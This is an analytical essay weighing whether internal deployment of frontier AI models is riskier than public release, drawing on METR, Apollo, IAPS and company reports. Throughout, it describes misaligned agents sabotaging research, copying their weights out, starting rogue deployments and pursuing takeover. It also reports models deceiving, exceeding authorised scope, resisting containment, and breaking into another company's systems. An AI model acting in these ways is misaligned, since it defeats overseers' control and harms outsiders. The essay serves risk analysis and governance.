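# The case that internal deployment carries the highest stakes of frontier AI use

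## What internal deployment is and what the claim says

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model inside the organisation that developed it. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use their newest models for their own programming and research weeks or months before customers can use them, and some models may never go on sale. Yet many company safety policies focus on public release. Since early 2025, several researchers have argued that internal deployment is dangerous and neglected, and some say it is the most dangerous use of these models.

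A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act over many steps with little human direction. Developers add safeguards to the models they sell. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor their use and restrict their permissions. Developers also make helpful-only models, which are versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and use them in research, for instance to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

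A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. The term covers modest cases as well as dramatic ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview finds no dangerous coherent goals in the model, but records a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

### The definition and three hard cases

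The usual definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. There, internal deployment means making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". A new model that writes code for a company's engineers while customers still have its predecessor clearly qualifies, but other cases are less clear.

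Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate internal deployment from development, the stage at which engineers have built a tool but have not yet put it into operation. A deployed system, on their account, performs tasks and produces value for the organisation. A model that a developer runs only in safety tests does neither, so it is not yet deployed. Apollo Research draws a similar line in its legal memorandum *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act exempts research and testing that come before a developer puts a system into service, and Apollo reads "service" as including service inside the company. The line is easy to lose because developers also use models to run evaluations. A model that grades or probes other models for its developer is performing tasks and is therefore deployed, while the model being tested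 is not.

A public model that staff use with extra permissions is harder to classify. Taken literally, the word "exclusively" in Apollo's definition seems to exclude it, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the definition for that reason. It instead counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research itself, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining core systems. The paper argues that how much autonomy a company gives a model, and what controls it places around it, matter just as much when the public can buy the same model. It prefers the term "unreleased" for models that nobody outside can use, and treats their special problems, such as the difficulty of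 judging their capabilities from outside, as a separate subject. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, including public models where the internal version has enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the definition covers systems rather than models. The weights may be the same as the public model's, but a company that connects them to its private code and lets them launch training runs has a system no customer can use, which fits Apollo's wording well enough. The definitions still differ when staff use the public product for AI research on the same terms as everyone else, which Charnock and colleagues would count as internal deployment and Apollo would not. Under either definition, a public model with extra permissions raises questions about access and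 oversight but gives its developer no lead over the public in raw capability.

In a limited release, a developer gives a few chosen partners access to a model. This is not internal deployment, because even one outside customer ends exclusivity, but it is hardly public deployment either. The classification can have consequences, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rulebook, requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic did so on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, but many of its launch partners had already been using it for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably broke its rule. The policy does not define public deployment, but according to the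 post, any deployment outside the company should count, especially to partners whose software reaches most of the internet.

Others have drawn the line elsewhere for other purposes. Anthropic's risk update leaves out dangers from external use because the model was not generally available. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures, also doesn't count limited release as public deployment, and guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits of public deployment. Limited release is best treated as its own category, because the public learns little more about such a model than about an internal one, but the developer no longer controls who uses it.

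### How the argument arose

The debate in its present form began in January 2025, when METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, objected to treating a test just before release as the main safety check. That approach makes sense for cars and toys because the customer is the person most at risk, so a crash test or a check for choking hazards only has to happen before the sale.

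A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. METR named three dangers. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and agents may pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying their own weights off the company's computers. METR added that this last danger could arise even during training, so a model can be dangerous while it is still being tested and has not been deployed in any sense. Testing a model just before release does little or nothing to address these dangers. METR preferred to compare AI companies to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take strict precautions long before anyone uses the results.

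Steven Adler makes the same comparison in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. He wrote that a defective prototype car on a company campus cannot hit a pedestrian in town, whereas a pathogen can leak. One reader objected that a prototype aeroplane can crash onto bystanders. That is true, so AI is not alone in threatening outsiders before sale. Adler replied that he also had in mind a breach of containment that nobody can repair. That seems the better ground for the analogy, because a crashed aeroplane, unlike a leaked pathogen, does not copy itself.

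Apollo's primer followed in April 2025. It started from a forecast, which Apollo attributed to the companies and to independent experts, that AI systems may match or surpass human abilities by 2030. Apollo said the most advanced of those systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, and it found almost no governance of that stage. It identified autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of an internal model.

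The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, then described the dangers in more detail. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney described internal models as prime targets for theft, misuse and sabotage by sophisticated attackers, including states. They also said a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, leak itself outside the company, or corrupt the development of later models. In the institute's 2026 report, Delaney and colleagues sort the dangers by whether an AI agent or a human insider starts them, and consider means, motive and opportunity in each case.

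Four developers gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

### The argument, premise by premise

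The case is scattered over these works, and no one of them sets it out in full. Assembled, it runs:

1. The strongest models exist inside their developers first.
2. They run there with fewer restrictions and more access than customers' versions have.
3. They help to build their successors, so faults and advantages compound.
4. Outsiders cannot see problems in time to act.
5. Together these facts outweigh the much larger number of people who use public models.

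If all five hold, internal deployment is the most dangerous use of frontier AI.

Premise 1 is almost trivially true, since a company must have a model before it can sell it. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before it was announced. This early access adds to the danger only if the internal model is well ahead of the public one and staff put it to serious use in the meantime.

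Premise 2 combines fewer restrictions with more access, which matter for different reasons. Fewer restrictions, above all the absence of refusals in helpful-only models, mainly help a human who wants to do harm, while more access mainly increases the damage a misaligned agent could do. Kwon and Casper point out that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, but an internal research system might do both.

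Premise 3 extends the argument from a single model to the models that follow it. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". A model that writes training data or training code can pass a fault on to the next model, which may then do the same work more skillfully. Advantages compound in the same way. A company whose model speeds up its research gets a better model sooner, and if it keeps that model to itself, its power over everyone else grows.

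Premises 1, 2 and 4 also partly depend on this one. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to release models that would speed up a competitor's research. That would widen the gap between internal and public models and make the best models harder for outsiders to see. Research agents need broad access to code and computing power, and if they work at superhuman speed, the people overseeing them could struggle to keep up. If automated AI research stalls, the other premises would be weaker, though not false.

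Premise 4 rests on the difference in outside scrutiny between public and internal models. When a public model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal model unless the company chooses to disclose the problem. The words "in time" matter because even a full and honest account a year later is of little use if a flawed model has already trained two generations of successors.

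Premises 1 to 4 do not establish premise 5, which compares the stakes of internal and public deployment. Public models have far greater exposure, meaning far more occasions on which they could cause harm. Internal deployment has higher stakes only if its average occasion is more dangerous by a larger factor than the one by which public occasions outnumber internal ones. Someone could accept the claims about capability, access, successors and secrecy and still think public deployment has higher stakes because it has so many more users.

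### Theft as a separate strand

Model weights can be stolen even if nobody uses the model, though arguments about internal models often include this risk. METR made the distinction between possession and use in a footnote. A company can end the risks of public use by withdrawing the model, and those of internal use by telling its staff to stop using it, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist without strong security.

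Theft also does not clearly favour one side of the comparison, since the developer of a public model has weights to guard too. Delaney and colleagues think an internally deployed model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that an unreleased model is more valuable to steal, because a rival state that wants to be at the leading edge must take it rather than wait for the public one. This argument concerns the value of unreleased models, and it bears on internal use only where that use makes theft possible, as when an agent or an employee with authorised access copies the weights out.

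### A strong claim and a weak one

People use the same heading for a weak claim, that internal deployment is dangerous and neglected, and a strong claim, that it is the most dangerous use of frontier AI. Premises 1 to 4 are enough for the weak claim, and perhaps more than enough, but the strong claim also needs premise 5.

Most of the literature makes the weak claim. METR called testing before release crucial and asked for more work on other measures because they were "much more neglected", but it did not rank internal use above public use. Adler complained that companies mostly did not monitor their own use. Kwon and Casper, like Charnock and colleagues, argue that internal use carries high stakes and that outsiders know too little about it, which could be true even if public use carried higher stakes.

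Other authors take intermediate positions. Delaney and colleagues write that the risks of internal models are "distinct from, and sometimes greater than" those of external ones. Apollo's primer says that the risks of internal systems may come to exceed those of external systems, which is a version of the strong claim conditional on how capable the systems become.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* comes nearer to the strong claim when it says the most capable systems pose the biggest risks to society and are the hardest to monitor. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies harden internally deployed models first, because these probably include the most capable and potentially dangerous models. But both passages rank models rather than uses, and a model that is the most dangerous in existence while it is internal may still do most of its harm after release.

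*Beware delaying public deployment* addresses that difficulty directly. Its author imagines a company using one AI internally to build a much stronger successor, which it then releases. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does so after release. The author grants that a takeover from inside the company would require more capability, but still considers internal deployment the better place to intervene, because the internal model's goals shape the successor's and by release it is probably too late. In a footnote, the author concludes that a model nearly or fully able to automate AI research should be released to the public before its developer uses it for that research, since public use has lower stakes. This is the strong claim, but it applies only to AI research done internally by models at or near the point of automating it, and it ranks internal use first as the cause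 of a catastrophe that happens after release.

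## How to compare the risks of public and internal use

Premise 5 is that internal use has higher stakes than public use. "Stakes" can mean how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone can undo it, or who suffers it. People who agree on all the facts may still rank the two uses differently because they care about different factors.

The total risk from an AI agent can rise even as its failures become rarer, because each failure can do more damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, called the "blast radius". It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing with the models' capabilities and access. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take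 down an internal service. A year later, it routinely gave them that access.

Reversibility can mean that a harm can be undone or that its cause can be stopped. If someone dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, the harm is irreversible, but the developer can still correct or withdraw the chatbot before it harms anyone else. If an agent or an employee copies a model's weights out of the company, the developer can neither undo the harm nor correct or withdraw the copy. Delaney and colleagues point out that the new holder can even remove the model's safety training.

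Both internal and public use can harm people who don't use the models. METR warned of this risk from internal use, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models in internal security tests, mainly one that the company had not released, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Fraud written with the help of a public chatbot can also hurt people who have no account with it. The two uses differ more clearly in whether people consent to the risk. METR objected that developers who build models in secret put people at risk without their knowledge, and someone who gives that objection weight could think internal use worse even if both uses did equal harm.

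### A formula and an invented example

Severity and likelihood fit into a simple formula:

Expected harm = exposures × chance of harm per exposure × loss per harm

One conversation or one agent run counts as one exposure. The loss is the average size of the harms that occur, in any unit. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Exposures per week | Chance of harm per exposure | Harmful events per week | Loss per event | Expected harm per week |
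|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Internal use | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | unknown | equal to the loss |

In this example, public use has 10,000 times as many exposures as internal use, but each internal exposure is 100 times as likely to go wrong. Public use therefore causes 100 small harms a week, while internal use causes one harm of unknown size. Internal use is worse only if that one harm is more than 100 times as severe as a small public one.

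The threshold changes greatly when the guesses change. If 1 agent run in 10,000 caused harm, internal use would produce 100 events a week and would be worse than public use if each event did more than 1 unit of harm. If agent runs were only as risky as public conversations, internal use would produce one event every hundred weeks, and that event would have to do more than 10,000 units of harm for internal use to be worse. Nobody knows the real chances to within a factor of 100, so the formula can't settle which use is worse, but it does show which number a given conclusion depends on.

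Average loss is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a few very rare events can account for most of it. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 internal events cause almost no loss and the remaining one causes a loss of 10 million units. The average is then about 1,000 units, which makes internal use ten times worse than public use. But at one event a week, the disaster would happen about once in 190 years. We would therefore expect a few years without a disaster whether internal use carried this risk or was harmless.

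Delaney and colleagues say a company should argue that internal use of a model poses little more risk than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. It need not prove that the model poses no risk. The same test applies to release. If criminals can already buy an equally capable model elsewhere, one more such model adds less harm than its number of users would imply. That reduction doesn't apply to a model well ahead of everything on sale, whether its developer releases it or keeps it internal. One weakness of the test is that every dangerous release raises the baseline risk, which makes the next internal model look safer.

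### The case that public use is worse

The argument from exposure begins with the number of users. OpenAI alone had passed 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, as reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item based on a Bloomberg report. The weekly figure had been 900 million in February.

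Some of those people mean harm. If 1 user in 100,000 wanted to use ChatGPT for a serious crime (an invented rate), 12,000 such people would be using it every week. At the same rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would have about a 5% chance of employing even one, before any vetting. An outside criminal whose request fails can also reword it, open another account or copy a method that worked for someone else, so a safeguard that stops nearly every attempt may still let a determined person through.

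Ordinary use can cause harm without anyone intending it. A model that gives dangerous advice once in 100 million answers looks very safe to any one user, but at 10 billion answers a week it gives such advice a hundred times a week. Much of the literature on internal risk leaves out mistakes. Delaney and colleagues, for example, exclude cases where a model writes bad code because the task is too hard for it, and focus on deliberate harm by models or people. That limit is reasonable for a guide to risk reporting, but a comparison of public and internal use would be skewed if it counted accidents on only one side.

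METR argued that testing before release is not enough, but accepted that it can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Developers also associate public use with scale. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the heading on internal deployment is about testing alignment and monitoring behaviour, while the one on external deployment is about protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale".

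Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview seems to be the best single piece of evidence that public use is riskier. In April 2026, when its own staff were already using the model, Anthropic judged the potential harm too great for general release. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic did so because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and broad availability would have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic therefore treated public use of the model as more dangerous than internal use. The decision is not neutral evidence, because Anthropic gets most of the benefit of internal use and outsiders would bear much of any harm. Still, it is hard to see how a few thousand employees could have attacked as many targets as criminals worldwide with access to the model.

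*Beware delaying public deployment* favours early release, but concedes that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. The effect over the following one to five years is less clear, because wide release also gives defenders the model and shows society what is coming. The balance may depend on the kind of attack. The paper suggests that biological attacks probably favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but that developers can train models to refuse help with biological weapons without hampering defenders as much as refusals on cyberattacks would. It rates the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos as quite low.

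The exposure argument is strongest for harms that many people can cause separately, such as fraud, hacking and bad advice. It is weaker where one actor with unusual access could do most of the damage, because another million ordinary users would then add little to the risk.

### Why counting staff understates internal use

Comparing a few thousand employees with a billion users understates internal use, because agents now do much of the work inside these companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and some of them now build tools to keep track of agents instead.

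Growth at OpenAI has been even faster when measured by output in tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median researcher's monthly output across Codex and ChatGPT rose more than 50-fold, and that of the median employee in a legal role rose 13-fold. A count of staff would have shown almost none of this growth.

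Neither figure measures exposure exactly. Token counts show how much a model wrote, but a long report may be harmless while a one-line command deletes a database. If the agents' hours include time spent waiting for a human, the six-to-one ratio overstates how much they do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that such waiting caused 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. However, the ratio covers only interactive agents, so any that run without a person in the conversation would add to it.

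An agent run is not comparable to a conversation, since one run may last hours and involve a thousand actions. The choice of unit does not affect the expected harm, as long as the chance of harm is measured in the same unit. Suppose each of the million weekly runs in the invented example consists of 1,000 actions. Internal use then has a billion exposures, but the chance of harm per action is about a thousandth of the chance per run, so the expected harm is the same. It would be a mistake to count each employee as one more chatbot user and apply the chance of harm from a single conversation, because a chance of harm per employee has to include everything that the employee's agents do.

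Outside use is becoming more agentic too. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't software developers. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Agents therefore raise exposure from both internal and outside use. Adoption is lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it, but the outside population is much larger.

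Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents' actions. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing what a company spends on running models for research with what it pays its researchers. Any of these figures would track internal use better than a headcount, though none is a count of exposures.

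### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats exposures as independent and counts them equally. Copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same weights and so tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week, and they fail independently, about one fails per week and more than ten almost never fail together. If they all share one flaw and the same event triggers it in every copy, all 1,000 fail together in one week out of 1,000, and none fail in the other weeks. Both cases average one failure a week, but a security team that can handle ten failures at once would cope in the first case and be overwhelmed in the second. Correlation therefore raises the expected harm whenever a thousand simultaneous failures do more harm than a thousand spread over twenty years.

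Copies of a public model also share the same weights, so their failures can be correlated too. A flaw in a popular model could reach a billion people in the same week. Correlated failures may be worse inside a developer because models there also check other models' work. If the checker has the same flaw as the agent, it may miss the failures it is meant to catch.

The chance of harm from each exposure can also rise with the number of exposures, though the formula treats the two as unrelated. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users for permission at each step. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they gave each one. So if one person oversees twice as many agents, the expected harm may more than double.

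Then there are harms that alter the odds of later ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of AI research, for instance by corrupting the data or code that trains the next model, could compound over time and be hard to detect. The arithmetic is simple enough to show with invented numbers. Suppose the weekly internal event in the earlier example costs only 10 units, well short of the 100 it needs. But suppose it is a fault that each generation of models passes to the next with probability *q*, doing another 10 units of harm each time. The total expected loss is then

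10 + 10*q* + 10*q*² + … = 10 / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 50%, the total is 20 units and public use is still worse. At 90% the two uses are equally bad, and at 95% the total is 200 units and internal use is twice as bad. This calculation favors internal use because it assumes that a more capable successor does no more damage with the same fault. Whether faults persist at close to these rates is an empirical question, and the answer could reverse the ranking even if today's failure rates stayed the same.

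Public use also has delayed effects. Once a model is on sale, rival companies can use it for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, because it brings dangerous models sooner and shrinks the leading developer's lead. Release also has a benefit, since it lets outsiders find faults and prepare for stronger models. A full comparison would count both the harm and the benefit, but there is no agreed way to quantify either.

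### Takeover from inside or after release

All these difficulties arise together in the most severe case, in which a misaligned model takes control from humanity. The same essay concedes that a takeover from inside a company requires more capability, but doesn't explain why in detail. A plausible reason is that a released model already runs in many organisations and deals with millions of people, whereas a model inside one company must first get past that company's controls or win over its staff.

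The concession concerns a complete takeover. The early steps may be easier from inside a developer, where models often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible in early 2026 and expected that they could become substantially more robust within months. Such a deployment would still be far from control of the world. A misaligned model would probably find it easier to start a takeover inside a developer and to finish it after release.

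The essay replies that by the time a model is released, it is probably too late to intervene. It illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a model that has fully automated AI research builds a misaligned successor in late 2027. By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to the successor. A later descendant kills off humanity, but not until 2030.

The author thinks that refusing to release the successor would probably fail. A model capable of taking over might pass as safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release, or escape from the company. Thieves might also take its weights and deploy it themselves. Even if none of that happened, the model would be so useful that competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release it.

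The reply is persuasive about where to intervene, but it does not quite show that internal use causes more of the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe after release if its predecessor did not help build it, and a 3% chance if a misaligned predecessor did. Removing the predecessor's influence would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, while withholding the successor would lower it by all 3, if it could not take over from inside the company. By that measure, release is the larger cause. But if attempts to withhold such a model succeed only one time in ten, trying to withhold it lowers the risk by 0.3 points. Trying to remove the predecessor's influence is then the better plan, provided it works more than 15% of the time.

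The comparison therefore depends heavily on how firmly an earlier model sets the aims of a later one. The author expects the goals of misaligned models to persist through successive generations better than the goals and wisdom of aligned ones. The author grants that internal deployment matters less where they do not persist. If developers could reliably detect and correct inherited aims before release, most of the 2 points in the example would disappear, and the remaining risk would come mainly from public deployment.

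## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

How much premise 1 matters depends on how far internal models are ahead of public ones, which can be measured as a delay or as a capability lead. The delay is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its public release. The capability lead is the difference in ability between the developer's best internal model and the best public model, whoever made it. A long delay gives a company no lead if a rival has meanwhile released an equally capable model. A company can also have a lead without a delay if it sells a model as soon as its staff get it but stops customers from using some of its strongest abilities.

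### Internal periods from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues write that such periods have since become shorter, citing the three weeks that contractors spent safety testing GPT-5. According to their footnote, three weeks is only how long METR had the model before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer, so the difference between the two delays could be smaller than these figures suggest.

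According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a small group of partners. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, which its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So in most fields, customers got roughly what Anthropic's staff had been using 15 weeks earlier.

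In a few fields they did not get it even then. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass the risky ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also reports that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

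The classifiers also cover some work on building frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. It says this coverage should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But its own staff use Mythos 5 for research and engineering, so Anthropic keeps a small lead in the field that premise 3 depends on, however quickly it releases its models.

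### What the US government's restrictions added

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off all of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered the company's foreign employees. The order therefore restricted internal use too, although it did not bar American staff.

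The government imposed the controls after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it.

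OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House asked the company to start with a small group of partners, the first time the government had made such a request of an American developer before a launch. OpenAI complied, releasing the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July, but said that this kind of process should not become the default. A White House official later told Axios that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release a model (*Scoop*, 2026).

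The government's request delayed GPT-5.6's public release by about two weeks. OpenAI probably had the model for at least six weeks before the public did, because it had been previewing it with the government for a month before the limited launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *Beware delaying public deployment* lists both government restrictions and Anthropic's decision on Mythos as delays that widen the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's decision caused a much longer delay than the government restrictions did.

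Future delays could be longer. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before wider release (Fortune, 2026). This could add up to a month to the delay if a company would otherwise have been ready to release, but may add nothing if the company uses the time for its own testing.

### Turning a delay into a difference in ability

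A rough sum can turn these delays into capability. METR reported in November 2026 that models' time horizon, the length of task that they complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that internal and public models both improve at that rate and that the public ones simply run late. Then

Lead in time horizon = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The right-hand column below shows what would happen if AI research sped up so much that the doubling time halved.

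| Delay | Lead if doubling takes 3.6 months | Lead if doubling takes 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

At the current rate, the 15 weeks between Anthropic first using Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 amount to a lead of about 1.9 times. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by two weeks, which amounts to a lead of only 1.1 times.

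A company could keep the same release schedule and still pull much further ahead of the public, because halving the time that time horizons take to double squares the company's lead. If time horizons took, say, seven months to double in GPT-4's day, its six months of internal use gave OpenAI a lead of about 1.8 times. At the 2026 rate, three months of internal use would give the same lead.

The calculation assumes smooth progress, but models improve in steps. If a company finishes a new model every four months and keeps each one internal for six weeks, then for those six weeks its staff have a model one full step ahead of the public's, with a time horizon about 2.2 times as long. For the remaining eleven weeks or so, customers have the same model as the staff. The 1.3 in the table is a geometric average over the whole cycle, so it rarely matches the company's actual lead on a given day.

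Anthropic found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, so 1.3 times probably understates how far ahead its staff were in March 2026. But staff first received an early version, so counting from that day treats them as having the finished model before they did.

A time horizon three times as long also does not make a model three times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the danger may depend on whether a model has one particular ability, such as exploiting unknown software flaws by itself, as Mythos Preview could. A modest improvement that gives a model such an ability could matter more than a large one that falls short of it or comes well after the model has it.

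*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an essay written at the start of April 2026, offers an independent guess to compare with the sum. It estimates the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. It puts the best public models at a bit over an hour and the best internal ones at a bit below two hours. That is a lead of perhaps 1.5 to 1.8 times, or two to three months of progress at METR's rate. These figures are best guesses made before Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview, but they fit the known delays fairly well. If they are right, internal models in early 2026 were only moderately better than public ones.

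The same essay raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones. In that case OpenAI's capability lead was negative, at least for engineering, because outsiders could subscribe to a better model than OpenAI's staff had internally. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about the leading company. A trailing developer may run unreleased models with weak safeguards and broad access, which is dangerous for other reasons, but those models need not be stronger than the ones already on sale.

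### Signs of a wider gap in autumn 2026

Evidence from later in the year points to a larger lead. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly in alignment tests (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

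That predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale earlier the same month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that observers expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. So within weeks of releasing its best model, OpenAI apparently had a much more capable one that the public could not use. Cancelling the release also left this gap with no fixed end, since it closes only when the public gets an equally good model. OpenAI's staff may not have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, though, because a company that distrusts a model enough to cancel its release may also stop using it internally.

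The most direct testimony came two months later in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

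The report has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as one worried employee's opinion. But "far more powerful" could describe a twofold lead or a tenfold one, and people who already think a model is too dangerous to release may describe its abilities more strongly than a benchmark would justify.

Mathematics offers evidence that outsiders can check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that the internal models are very strong, but not how much stronger they are than public ones. Measuring that gap would require giving a public model the same problems, with equal computing power and expert guidance, and counting how many it solved.

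Mathematical results may also overstate these models' general ability. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches, discard the ones that fail and train on the ones that work. The essay from April estimated that on tasks that are easy to check, AI systems with a lot of computing power could often do work that would take the best human experts many months. On ordinary engineering work at Anthropic, the best internal model matched a typical engineer only on tasks that take up to about five hours. A research prototype that proves famous theorems could therefore be only slightly better than the public model at running a company's computer systems or deceiving its staff.

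That explanation probably does not account for the whole gap. Mills's sources also described rapid advances in science, cybersecurity and AI research, and the July break-in at Hugging Face, mainly the work of an unreleased OpenAI model, showed skill outside mathematics. The autumn evidence makes it fairly likely that the lead is larger than it was in April, but provides no good way to estimate its size.

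### Whether companies will keep their best models internal

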